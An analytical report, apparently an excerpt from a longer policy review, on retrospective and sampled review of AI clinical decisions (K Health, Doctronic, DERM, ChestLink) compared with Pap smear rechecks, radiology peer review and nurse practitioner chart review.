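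## Retrospective review of AI in urgent care and image reading

A physician who reviews a decision weeks later may know what the biopsy showed, whether the patient came back and whether the treatment did any harm. Researchers have reviewed AI decisions this way in urgent care, skin cancer diagnosis and chest X-ray reading. In most of these studies a clinician was also responsible for the patient, so few of the AI's mistakes affected care, and the results are estimates of how the AI would have done alone.

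### Urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied a virtual clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles. Before each video visit, an AI system built by the company K Health asked the patient roughly 25 questions, read their health record and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The physician had to scroll down to see these suggestions, and nobody knows how often they did.

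The researchers started with 1,023 visits from about a month in mid-2024 and kept the 733 for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, on which the AI had done well in earlier work. They then excluded 94 incomplete records, 45 visits handled by clinicians who weren't physicians, and 133 in which the AI had withheld its recommendations because it could not confidently determine whether the patient needed an emergency department. That left 461 visits, so the results cover only the AI's more confident recommendations for symptoms on which it had already done well.

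The AI and the physician counted as agreeing only if they matched on the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the laboratory tests and any referral. They agreed in 262 visits (56.8%).

Four physicians with at least 10 years' experience then served as adjudicators, reviewing all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements. Each of these agreements counted about three times in the results to make up for the ones left out. For each case, two adjudicators independently spent about 20 minutes reading the patient's answers and the transcript of the video visit, then rated both sets of recommendations.

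| Rating | AI | Treating physician |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimal** | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| **Reasonable** | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| **Inadequate** | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| **Potentially harmful** | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI scored higher than the physician in 20.8% of visits and lower in 11.3%, and they tied in the rest. When the AI scored higher, the physician had often skipped a useful test, departed from guidelines or failed to send the patient to be seen in person. Physicians did better at avoiding needless emergency referrals and at handling patients whose story changed between the questionnaire and the video call.

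In 1.8% of visits, the adjudicators rated both the AI's and the physician's recommendations as potentially harmful. These visits accounted for nearly two thirds of the AI's potentially harmful recommendations. Reviewing only disagreements would have missed any of these visits in which the AI and the physician made the same mistake.

The adjudicators often disagreed with each other. If two adjudicators' scores for either the AI or the physician were more than one level apart, such as "optimal" against "inadequate", a third joined them to discuss the case. This happened in 114 of the 199 cases where the AI and the physician disagreed (57%), but in only 2 of the 85 where they agreed. Two experienced physicians with 20 minutes and a full transcript therefore usually couldn't settle the cases where a verdict was most needed. The paper reports good agreement in the final scores (a kappa of 0.756,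 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the adjudicators recorded those scores after the discussions.

This kind of review takes a lot of physician time. The individual readings alone would have taken about 230 physician hours for 284 visits. At the same pace, having two reviewers for each of the 1,000 patients in Doctronic's retrospective phase would take about 670 hours, compared with 50 hours for one reviewer spending three minutes on each.

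### How Doctronic's study reached 99.2%

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) also studied virtual urgent care, and reported that the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 496 of 500 visits (99.2%). Doctronic cited this study in its proposal to Utah. Much of the gap between this rate and the 56.8% at Cedars-Sinai probably comes from different definitions of agreement.

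In each visit, Doctronic's AI interviewed the patient by text and wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received the note and then saw the patient by video. Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the AI's note with the clinician's and assessed whether the plans were compatible and safe, allowing for minor differences. It matched the AI's first diagnosis to the clinician's in 405 visits (81%), and at least one of the AI's top four in 477 (95.4%).

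One published example shows how loose "aligned" could be. A woman had a sore throat and an upset stomach. The AI's first diagnosis was a viral infection, and its plan was a strep test, with amoxicillin if the test was positive. On the video call, the clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat the patient for it. GPT-4 scored the plans as concordant. Under the Cedars-Sinai rule, the different diagnosis alone would have made this a disagreement.

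The clinician's plan in that case was to go over the plan from the intake with the patient, and the AI had done the intake, so GPT-4 was to some extent comparing the AI's plan with itself. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that giving clinicians the note first may have anchored them, and say their findings show agreement rather than accuracy. They didn't follow up the patients.

A physician reviewed the visits in which GPT-4 found no match between the first diagnoses. The paper reports 97 such visits, although 405 matches out of 500 would leave 95.

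| Physician's verdict on the mismatches | Visits |
|---|---|
| **Same diagnosis in different words** | 36 |
| **AI better** | 35 |
| **Clinician better** | 9 |
| **Impossible to tell** | 17 |

If GPT-4 was wrong about those 36, the first diagnoses matched in about 88% of visits. But the physician didn't examine the 405 matches, where GPT-4 could have mistaken different diagnoses for the same one.

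The study provides little evidence about prescription renewals. The most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, which mostly get better regardless of what is prescribed, and a plan can list several tests and treatments to allow for uncertainty. A renewal is a yes-or-no decision about a drug the patient may take for years. It often depends on a kidney test or a blood count that the patient can't report, and no clinician talks to the patient afterwards to get the missing information.

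High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every request is sound. Suppose 2% of renewal requests should be refused. A system that approved everything would agree with a perfect physician 98% of the time but catch none of the dangerous requests. A useful test needs many patients who should not get their refill, and the study of a week of urgent-care visits wasn't designed to include them. Utah's pilot, in which the first physician agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, is better evidence despite its weaknesses.

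### Blinding and hindsight

Knowing which recommendation came from the AI may lead a reviewer to rate it higher or lower, and neither study managed to hide the source. At Cedars-Sinai, the AI's recommendations had a structured format that the physicians' notes lacked. Doctronic's reviewer learned to recognise the AI's notes within a few pairs. K Health paid for the Cedars-Sinai study, and K Health employees took part in the adjudication. Everyone who wrote the Doctronic paper owns equity in Doctronic. None of this proves that the ratings were unfair, but someone outside either company could have rewritten the AI's and the physicians' recommendations in one template before the reviewers saw them.

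Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. A radiologist who knows that a patient has lung cancer will look harder at a faint shadow on last year's X-ray, and may conclude that anyone should have seen it. Knowing how bad the outcome was also affects judgements of care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in cases that had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings of "appropriate" was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

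The Cedars-Sinai adjudicators had a mild form of this problem, because they read the transcript of a conversation that took place after the AI had made its recommendations. If a patient denied being breathless in the questionnaire and then reported it on the call, the AI's advice would look poor. It should count as poor in an estimate of how safe the AI would be alone, since the patient would have received the wrong advice, but not in an assessment of the AI's reasoning, since the AI had been given the wrong information.

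A reviewer can judge both the AI's decision and the patient's care in two steps. The case file is first mixed in with files of patients who came to no harm. The reviewer rates the decision from the file as it stood at the time and records the rating. The reviewer then learns the outcome and decides whether the patient got the right care. A case that passes the first step but fails the second suggests that the AI needs more information. If it fails both, the AI probably needs better judgement.

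### DERM's route to discharge without a dermatologist

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, classifies photographs of suspicious moles and other skin lesions. Staff in the National Health Service (NHS) photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying attachment. A dermatologist remotely reviews any case that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. Patients whose lesions are labelled benign can leave the urgent cancer pathway, with advice to come back if the lesion changes.

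For most of its time in the NHS, DERM has worked with a "second read", a pre-issuance review in which a clinician checks the case before anyone acts on the benign label. Reviewers can then check both the AI and the clinician against biopsies and later diagnoses.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with second reads and to move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence". NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests second reads for "an agreed number of interactions". Neither specifies the number of second reads or a pass mark, so hospitals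 have more discretion than Utah's companies do. NICE last reviewed its recommendations in March 2026 and left them unchanged.

West Middlesex University Hospital in London launched its autonomous pathway in July 2025 (Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*, 2025). The BBC's *AI used for skin cancer checks at London hospital* reported that DERM was helping doctors make decisions at more than 20 other hospitals. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that DERM was going live across all 18 NHS trusts in South East England. Skin Analytics (2026) says this extends the service to another 9 million people. It also says DERM could discharge up to a third of urgent skin cancer referrals there, which would free 13,500 consultant hours a year.

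Second reads must continue for only one group, patients with black or brown skin. NICE and NHS England want a clinician to review every one of their cases for the full three years, because there is little data on how well DERM works for them. Black and Asian people account for fewer than 1 in 200 skin cancer diagnoses in the UK, according to NICE. The company reported no missed cancers in these patients. But even 10,000 cancers from a typical UK population would include fewer than 50 in these groups, and finding no misses among 50 would rule out only a miss rate above about 6%.

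### What the second read adds

NICE cites an estimate that DERM detects about 95% of skin cancers alone and around 98% with a second read. It also reports that second readers at two hospital trusts overturned 40 to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed.

As a rough illustration, suppose doctors refer 10,000 people whose lesions DERM can assess, and 6% of them have skin cancer, the national share for urgent referrals. DERM labels a third of the 10,000 as benign.

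| | DERM alone | DERM with second reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers among the 10,000** | 600 | 600 |
| **Cancers missed** | 30 | 12 |
| **Second reads** | 0 | about 3,300 |
| **Discharges overturned** | 0 | 1,300 to 1,700 |

The company charges £17 for a second read by its own dermatologist, so finding the 18 extra cancers would cost about £57,000, or £3,100 each. That seems a low price for finding a melanoma. The larger burden is the further assessment of everyone whose discharge the second reader overturned, between 74 and 93 people for each extra cancer. These people would take up many of the appointments that DERM was supposed to free. The estimates come from different services, so the totals are only illustrative, but they explain why hospitals are tempted to drop the second read even though it finds cancers.

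It's less clear that patients get faster care in return. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) examined 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced an AI system for skin lesions. The share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis fell at some trusts and rose at others.

### How many cancers DERM misses

Estimates of DERM's sensitivity are all fairly high, but they use different reference standards.

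| Data | Skin cancers detected | Melanomas detected | Human comparison, all skin cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NHS services, 2020–23** | 97% | 95% | None |
| **DERM-003 study** | 96.0% | Not in NICE's summary | 93.8%, face to face |
| **DERM-005 study** | 94.0% | Not in NICE's summary | 97.0%, from photographs |
| **NHS services, 2023–25** | about 97.7% | 96.9% | None |

The two comparisons with humans differ in direction, and the margins of error overlap in both. The NHS figures for 2020 to 2023 cover nearly 86,000 lesions, but only 27,747 had a usable outcome and were assessed with a recent version of the software.

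The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics. A dermatologist gave every lesion a second read, including those DERM called benign, which is a strength of the study. The reference standard was a biopsy for lesions that proved cancerous or pre-cancerous, and the dermatologist's opinion for benign lesions that nobody biopsied.

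DERM missed roughly 217 of 9,643 cancers, calculated from the published percentages. About half of the missed cancers were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, but around 59 were melanomas.

If DERM and the dermatologist both call a melanoma benign, nobody biopsies it, and it appears in the data as a correct discharge. Second readers who raise sensitivity from 95% to 98% catch about three of every five cancers that DERM misses. If the dermatologists here caught the same share and the remaining cancers never came to light, DERM missed about 360 cancers, and its miss rate was 3.7% instead of 2.3%. The dermatologists may have caught a larger share, or a smaller one if they knew DERM's result and trusted it.

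Another 26,000 lesions, 22.5% of those DERM assessed, had no confirmed outcome. If only 1% of these were cancers that DERM had classified as benign, the total number of missed cancers would be more than double the known number. There is no particular reason to expect a rate that high, but the data can't rule it out.

The choice of reference standard also changes how well DERM appears to perform on harmless lesions. It recognised 87.1% of those that dermatologists had diagnosed by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy had shown to be benign. Dermatologists biopsy lesions that look worrying, so the second group is much harder. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports a similar figure, 24.4%, for DERM+, another product from the company, in a study that included only biopsied lesions. In that study, DERM+ detected 93.7% of 126 melanomas and missed 8. Because the sample is small, the true detection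 rate could be anywhere from about 88% to 97%.

Skin Analytics prefers to report that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer. That is accurate on the company's data, but the figure depends on how common cancer is. About one in nine of the lesions with a known outcome was cancerous, so a system that cleared lesions at random would be right about 89% of those it cleared. A more useful figure is that about 50 of every 10,000 lesions DERM clears are cancers.

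Some results are now available for patients whom DERM discharged with no second read. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes a study of 8,391 patients at two hospitals, where DERM discharged 31% and 25% of patients by itself. It reports that false negatives were rare and that nobody found an adverse outcome "within available follow-up", but it gives neither the number of false negatives nor the length of follow-up. The percentages imply that DERM discharged between 2,100 and 2,600 people. At the company's own error rate, about a dozen of them would have had a cancer.

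### Normal chest X-rays

Autonomous reporting of chest X-rays in Europe began with ChestLink, whose task is even narrower. The software, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to issue reports without a radiologist, but only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reports the rest. A hospital first runs the software on its old X-rays to see how many it would have reported as normal and whether those reports would have been correct. Radiologists then check its reports on new patients before it reports alone.

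*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested the software on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists set the reference standard by labelling every X-ray, including the ones the AI cleared. The AI flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and all but one of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones.

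This is an impressive result, but the AI cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have saved radiologists less than 8% of their reports. It also cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, so 7.7% of the 130 it would have reported as normal were abnormal. That share is high despite the 99.1% sensitivity because nearly three quarters of these patients had an abnormal X-ray, so even a very small miss rate produced a noticeable share of wrong reports. The share would be much lower in a healthier population, such as people having X-rays for work.

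The specialists labelled what was visible on the X-ray, so they could not count a tumour hidden behind the heart, which a CT scan might show a month later. Once the AI reports alone, nobody labels the X-rays it clears unless the hospital has radiologists read a random sample of them.

### What appears only after the decision

Follow-up can reveal mistakes that both the AI and a careful reviewer would make from the original file. A biopsy can show that a harmless-looking mole was a melanoma. A patient who returns with a worse cough gives the clinic a reason to recheck the first X-ray, and a hospital admission or bad laboratory result after a prescription renewal gives it a reason to recheck the renewal. In the metformin example, the next blood test for the patient with failing kidneys would reveal the error that the AI and the reviewing physician both missed.

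But each kind of evidence covers only some patients. People whose lesions look harmless don't have biopsies. People who feel reassured may not return, or may go to a different hospital. Someone who has a bad reaction to a drug may stop taking it and tell nobody. If a service counts only the mistakes it learns about, it will look safest where patients are hardest to follow up.

Short follow-up can also miss harms that appear slowly. Suppose each missed skin cancer has a constant chance of coming to light over time, and half are found within a year. A study with six months of follow-up would then find only 29% of them. Slow kidney damage from a renewed drug could take even longer to appear. When a company reports that no patient came to harm, the length of follow-up matters as much as the number of patients.

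Disease registries can fill some of these gaps. NICE lists England's national cancer registry among the possible sources of data on DERM. If the NHS checked everyone DERM had discharged against the registry one, two and three years later, it would find cancers diagnosed at any English hospital, including those in patients who never went back to the original clinic. It would miss cancers in people who had moved abroad and cancers nobody had diagnosed yet, and it might include a few that developed after DERM's assessment. For prescriptions, insurers' records of hospital admissions could serve a similar purpose.

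### Review delay and recall

Waiting for outcomes gives reviewers better evidence, but it cannot help a patient who needed the decision reversed at once. This hypothetical table shows how quickly the chance to prevent harm shrinks. In it, harm occurs at a steady rate, and the left-hand column gives the time by which half of the patients who will be harmed have been harmed.

| Half of the harm occurs within | Still preventable after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
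|---|---|---|---|
| **1 day, such as an allergic reaction** | 50% | under 1% | almost none |
| **2 weeks, such as falls from low blood pressure** | 95% | 71% | 23% |
| **6 months, such as a missed slow-growing cancer** | over 99% | 97% | 89% |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that reviewers notice every error and staff reach every patient in time. If reviewers notice 60% of errors and staff reach 80% of the patients in time, a weekly review would prevent about 34% of the harm in the middle row, instead of 71%.

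Doctronic's contract sets no deadline for its retrospective reviews. A sensible contract would set one for each group of drugs. It could also keep pre-issuance review for any drug that can cause harm before a retrospective review could take place.

One review can't be both early enough to protect the patient and late enough to learn what happened. A service could check the file quickly within a day or so, then review a smaller number of patients several months later, using test results, admissions and return visits.

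When either review finds a mistake, the same mistake may have affected other patients. If a physician discovers that a renewal system has been ignoring a drug interaction, for example, the company needs to call the patient in that file and search for everyone else who takes both drugs. It can find them only if it has kept each patient's answers and recorded which version of the software made each decision.

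Image-reading systems are easier to review retrospectively because the hospital normally keeps the picture. When Skin Analytics releases a better version of DERM, it could run the new version on the photographs of patients whom the old one discharged. If the new version gave a different result for 200 of 10,000 lesions, dermatologists could read those 200 photographs in about 10 hours, at three minutes each, and call back the patients who need to be seen, some of whom would otherwise have waited until the lesion grew.

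## Results of sampled review in cervical screening, radiology and supervised practice

Health services audited samples of human work long before they used AI to make decisions. American laboratories have rechecked a tenth of their negative Pap smears for more than 35 years, radiologists score one another's old reports, and physicians in many states review some of nurse practitioners' charts. The Pap smear and radiology programmes found few individual mistakes and underestimated how many there were.

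### Why American laboratories recheck 10% of negative Pap smears

A Pap smear is a slide of cells from a woman's cervix. A technician called a cytotechnologist examines it under a microscope for cancer or its precursors. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2009) reports that articles in The Wall Street Journal in 1987 blamed missed cancers on "excessive workloads", weak quality control and poorly educated staff. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year, partly because of press coverage, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a report from the CDC, the US public health agency.

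The 10% recheck was required by law by April 1990, when the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that inspectors couldn't find records showing that one company was doing it. The company also couldn't produce slides and reports from about 100,000 smears. It told the inspectors that the slides were in a locked area off site and that it had lost the key. It's unclear why regulators chose 10% rather than 5% or 20%.

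Section 493.1274 of the US Code of Federal Regulations currently requires a laboratory to recheck at least 10% of the cases its cytotechnologists read as negative. The laboratory selects these cases at random but must include some from women at above-average risk of cervical cancer. A pathologist, a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must finish the review before the laboratory reports the result. Utah's monthly sampling takes place after issue, so it can't protect a patient in the same way.

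The rule also requires the laboratory, when a woman is found to have cancer or a high-grade lesion (an advanced precursor), to re-examine any negative slides it still has from her previous five years. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides a day, which over eight hours allows just under five minutes each. The laboratory must compare each person's results with its overall figures, since one careless worker can account for many of the errors. New York's standard, from the Wadsworth Center (2016), applies the 10% to each cytotechnologist separately, so a laboratory can't fill its sample with its best worker's slides.

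### How few missed lesions the sample finds

A 10% sample often contains no errors. In a CDC example, a laboratory examines 1,000 slides, finds 20 abnormal ones and misses another 5. If reviewers recheck a random 98 of the 980 slides the laboratory called negative, there is a 59% chance that the sample includes none of the 5 missed slides.

Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, compared 10% random review with two alternatives on 6,135 smears. One was a recheck of negative smears from women at higher clinical risk. The other was rapid prescreening, a quick look at every slide to check the full reading.

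| Method | Missed abnormal smears found | Time, relative to the 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Random 10% of negative smears** | 7 | 1 |
| **Negative smears from higher-risk women** | 32 | 2 |
| **Rapid prescreening of every smear** | 132 | 2 |

The published percentages imply that routine screening missed about 180 abnormal smears. Reviewing a random tenth of the negatives found 4% of these missed smears, or about 7, while rapid prescreening found 73% but took twice as long. The random tenth should have contained about 18 of the missed smears, so the reviewers probably overlooked more than half of those in their sample.

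Other evidence suggests that reviewers miss most of the errors in the cases they check. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed a trial with 25,124 slides. People who rechecked negative slides by hand missed 73% of the abnormal ones, more than three times the miss rate of the first reading. Manual rechecks found 11 abnormal slides and lowered the laboratory's false-negative rate by less than 1%, while rechecks with AutoPap, a computerised system, found 80 and lowered it by 5.7%. The manual result fits earlier evidence that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

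### Why a weak recheck makes a laboratory look good

A laboratory's false-negative rate is the number of abnormal slides it missed divided by the number it received. But the laboratory knows about a missed slide only if a reviewer finds it. The table shows what happens when a laboratory receives 1,000 abnormal slides, finds 800 on the first reading, and scales up the results of a sampled recheck to estimate how many it missed among all its negative slides.

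| Share of missed slides that reviewers recognise | Missed slides the laboratory counts | Sensitivity the laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 200 | 80% |
| **27%, as in the AutoPap trial's manual rechecks** | 54 | 94% |
| **10%** | 20 | 98% |

Laboratories that recheck cervical slides seem to miss many errors, which makes the first reading look more accurate than it was. Most American laboratories that recheck slides report sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%, according to Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, cites a laboratory that rechecked 200,000 slides in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. Gill, a cytology consultant, says there is "little incentive to rescreen well", because a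 laboratory that finds few errors can conclude that its first reading was excellent.

Prescreening partly solves this, because the slides still include the abnormal ones that the full reading will find. In a Montreal laboratory, staff spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 slides before colleagues read them in full without knowing the first verdict. *Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening* (Schenck, Ellison and Hanselaar, 2003) reports that prescreeners flag 65% of abnormal slides on average. If they are equally good at spotting the slides that the full reading misses, every 65 misses they catch imply 100 in total. With a correction of this kind, Renshaw and colleagues estimated the laboratory's sensitivity at 85 to 88%. Individual cytotechnologists ranged from 64% to 100%. These figures are still too high if the same slides are hard for everyone.

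Physicians could audit an AI prescribing system in a similar way, by reading a random mix of requests it had approved and requests it had correctly escalated, without knowing which were which. The share of escalated requests that the physicians would also have stopped gives an estimate of reviewer sensitivity without using fictional patients. The estimate would probably be too high, because problems the AI noticed are likely to be easier to spot than those it missed.

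### A quick look at every slide

In Britain, by contrast, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England had by 1999 adopted a rapid second look at all slides first read as negative or inadequate (Castanon, 2020, *Technological advances*). At least two Welsh laboratories mixed in slides known to be positive to test the reviewers.

Schenck (2000), in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, combined 14 studies of rapid reviewing. Based on the combined results, a rapid review of 100,000 negative slides would find about 180 abnormal ones, including 20 with high-grade lesions. A full recheck of a random 10,000 of those slides would find about 38, including 2 or 3 with high-grade lesions.

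Gill doubts that rapid review reliably improves quality, and a Brazilian study offers some support. In *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008) found 77 abnormal slides in a rapid review of 3,067 negatives. A full recheck of 370 negatives found 22. At that rate, a full recheck of all 3,067 would have found about 180, so the rapid review may have missed more than half. Reading was meant to take 60 seconds a slide, but reviewers needed between one and a half and just over four minutes, including changing slides and recording results.

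Even so, the rapid review found more than three times as many abnormal slides as the sample did. Utagawa and colleagues also object to the 10% rule on ethical grounds, asking why only a tenth of women should get a second review.

Laboratories can also concentrate their rechecks on the riskiest slides. In *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998), researchers rechecked every negative slide from clinics where more than 20% of results were positive, and 5% from clinics with lower rates. The share of false negatives was 5.9%, compared with 3% in a random 10% sample. As with the stratified samples discussed earlier, a laboratory must weight such results before using them to estimate its overall error rate.

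The closest equivalent for AI decisions is an automated reviewer that reads every case and passes doubtful ones to a physician. Cervical screening has already used software to decide how much human checking a slide needs. Wales introduced a system in 2012 that analysed slides for signs of cancer, and staff had to check only about 20% of those it classed as negative before the laboratory issued a result. (Wales has since made a test for human papillomavirus, the underlying cause of cervical cancer, the first step in screening, so far fewer slides need reading.)

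Cytology has a large advantage over prescription renewals because the reviewer has the same slide as the first reader. But a recheck can't catch every false negative. CDC distinguishes laboratory errors, in which the reader misses abnormal cells on the slide, from sampling errors, in which the cells never reached the slide and no recheck can find them. A creatinine result missing from a renewal file resembles a sampling error.

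The agency's working group preferred to invite women for new smears after a laboratory closed, instead of rereading their old slides. One reason was that a Rhode Island hospital had arranged a review of almost 30,000 slides and found that its laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases. The equivalent for a suspect renewal system would be to order new blood tests for the patients most at risk.

### Scoring a colleague's old report

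Radiologists often look at a patient's previous scan when they read a new one. RADPEER, a scheme run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), uses this habit to check earlier work. ACR's *RADPEER* explains that a radiologist who forms an opinion of the earlier report can score it on a standard scale and submit the score. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means a discrepancy over something radiologists wouldn't ordinarily be expected to catch, and 3 means a discrepancy over something they should catch most of the time. An added letter shows whether the discrepancy matters clinically.

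Scoring an old report while reading a new scan takes little extra work, because the radiologist already has the old images open. But the sample includes only patients who came back for another scan of the same area, and the new scan can make an old mistake look more obvious than it was. The reviewer may also be able to choose which reports to score.

In RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), Jennifer Broder, a radiologist at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, said colleagues may skip cases with significant errors because they don't want to give a poor score. Her department reported discrepancies in 1% of cases, but she didn't believe the figure, partly because she kept finding mistakes in her own work that nobody had pointed out.

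Radiologists can produce such a low rate by skipping a small share of reports out of tact. Suppose 50 of 1,000 old reports contain a discrepancy. If radiologists skip 40 of those 50 and score everything else, they will report 10 discrepancies in 960 cases, or about 1%, when the real rate is 5%.

*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* contrasts the low disagreement rates in programmes like RADPEER with blinded studies, where radiologists have disagreed in 30% of cases or more. Reluctance to criticise colleagues explains only part of the difference. Research studies also include more abnormal scans, which give radiologists more to disagree about, and ask them to record more findings than an ordinary report would contain.

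Physicians can reject an AI's decision without criticising a colleague, and the breast-screening study described earlier found that second readers overruled an AI more readily than they overruled a person. But a reviewer paid by the company has other reasons to be lenient. The simplest remedy is to have software pick the cases at random and record every case a reviewer opens but doesn't score.

### From scores to peer learning

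Many radiology departments have replaced scoring with peer learning, in which radiologists share and discuss instructive cases, including mistakes, without grading anyone. Larson, Broder and colleagues concluded in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (2020) that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown that score-based review validly measured radiologists' performance or meaningfully affected it.

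Replacing score-based peer review with peer learning can greatly increase participation. *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* reports that in one practice, the average number of radiologists taking part each month rose from 5 to 35. They submitted 36 "learning opportunities" a month, compared with 3 discrepancies a month before the change. The number of improvement projects rose from 5 to 61.

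Radiologists choose those 36 cases because they are interesting, so the count can't be turned into an error rate and doesn't mean that errors became 12 times as common. Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization* reported that some radiologists still want common standards, including a minimum number of cases to review each month. ACR has announced that RADPEER QI, which combines scoring with peer learning, will replace its own scheme.

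A company that runs an AI system also needs both, but it should keep them separate. A random sample gives the regulator an error rate. A separate collection of odd or worrying cases, which any physician or pharmacist could add to, shows engineers what to fix. Discussing a mistake may help other radiologists avoid it, but an AI system will keep making the same mistake until the company changes the software.

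### Next-morning review of trainees' scans

Trainee radiologists often report scans alone overnight so that emergency teams can act, and a senior radiologist reviews the reports the next morning. In the terms used for Utah's pilots, this is retrospective review with a deadline of a few hours.

*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 CT and MRI scans that 11 trainees reported over 21 nights in Nottingham, England.

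| Discrepancy with the consultant | Scans | Share of all scans |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor, with no effect on urgent care** | 88 | 8.9% |
| **Significant, but unlikely to cause lasting harm** | 38 | 3.8% |
| **Major, with a possible effect on long-term outcome** | 18 | 1.8% |
| **Total** | 144 | 14.5% |

In four fifths of the significant and major cases, the trainee hadn't mentioned the finding. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* gives similar results for 1,250 CT scans, with discrepancies in 14% and major ones in 6%.

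These rates are many times higher than the 1% at Lahey. Trainees make more mistakes than experienced radiologists, and emergency CT scans are difficult, so the true error rates probably differ. The review also differs because the consultant has to look at every scan and issue a final report, which makes it harder to pass over an error out of politeness.

Two years later, the Nottingham researchers checked the records of patients with discrepancies and found no documented harm. They suggest prompt correction may explain this, though the study had no comparison group. Finding no harm after 56 significant or major discrepancies is also consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 5%. The follow-up covered only errors the consultants had noticed, and because they could see the trainees' reports, they may have repeated some of the trainees' misses.

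If the hospital had reviewed a random 10% of these scans, consultants would have found about 6 of the 56 discrepancies that could have changed a patient's treatment, and the other 50 would have gone uncorrected.

Correction also depends on reaching the patient. Son, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies*, studied 759 discrepancies in emergency scans at a hospital in Seoul and excluded 73 because the patients were lost to follow-up. A prescribing company might have more trouble correcting an error, because its patients are at home and may already have taken the tablets.

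The trainee system is a good model for Utah's retrospective phase, which lacks that system's next-morning deadline and its consultants' access to the original evidence.

The Nottingham results also suggest that review should not be relaxed because of experience alone. The most senior trainees had discrepancies in 14.4% of their scans, compared with 12.7% for the most junior. The difference could easily be chance, and senior trainees may have taken harder cases, but a hospital that stopped checking them because they were senior would have left many errors uncorrected.

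### Chart review for nurse practitioners

Many US states require a nurse practitioner to have an agreement with a physician who reads some of their patients' charts. The amount of review varies widely.

| State | Charts the physician reviews |
|---|---|
| **Mississippi** | A random 10% each month or 20 charts, whichever is less |
| **Georgia** | All records with a controlled-substance prescription (quarterly), all with an adverse outcome (within 30 days of its discovery), and 10% of the rest each year |
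| **New York** | No set number, but review at least every three months |

The Mississippi rule comes from the Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure, and New York's comes from NYSED's *Collaborative practice with physicians*. The Georgia figures apply to standard agreements and come from a summary by Turitzin, *How many charts must a collaborating physician review for a Georgia NP* (2025). Turitzin's company serves nurse practitioners and physician assistants. California has no state quota and leaves the matter to each practice's procedures, according to Turitzin's *Chart Review Requirements by State (NP Guide)* (2026).

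None of these numbers seems to be based on a published calculation. Georgia's rule at least has a recognisable logic, because it concentrates review on dangerous drugs and on patients who came to harm. Mississippi requires charts that represent the variety of patients seen, but its limit of 20 is only 5% of the charts for a nurse practitioner with 400 patients a month. Finding no errors in 20 charts rules out only error rates above 14%.

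It's also unclear whether chart review at these levels improves care. Researchers could compare states with different quotas, but those states may also differ in what they let nurse practitioners do, who their patients are and how easily those patients can see a physician. A better test would be to randomly assign practices to different amounts of review and have outside clinicians assess care in each group.

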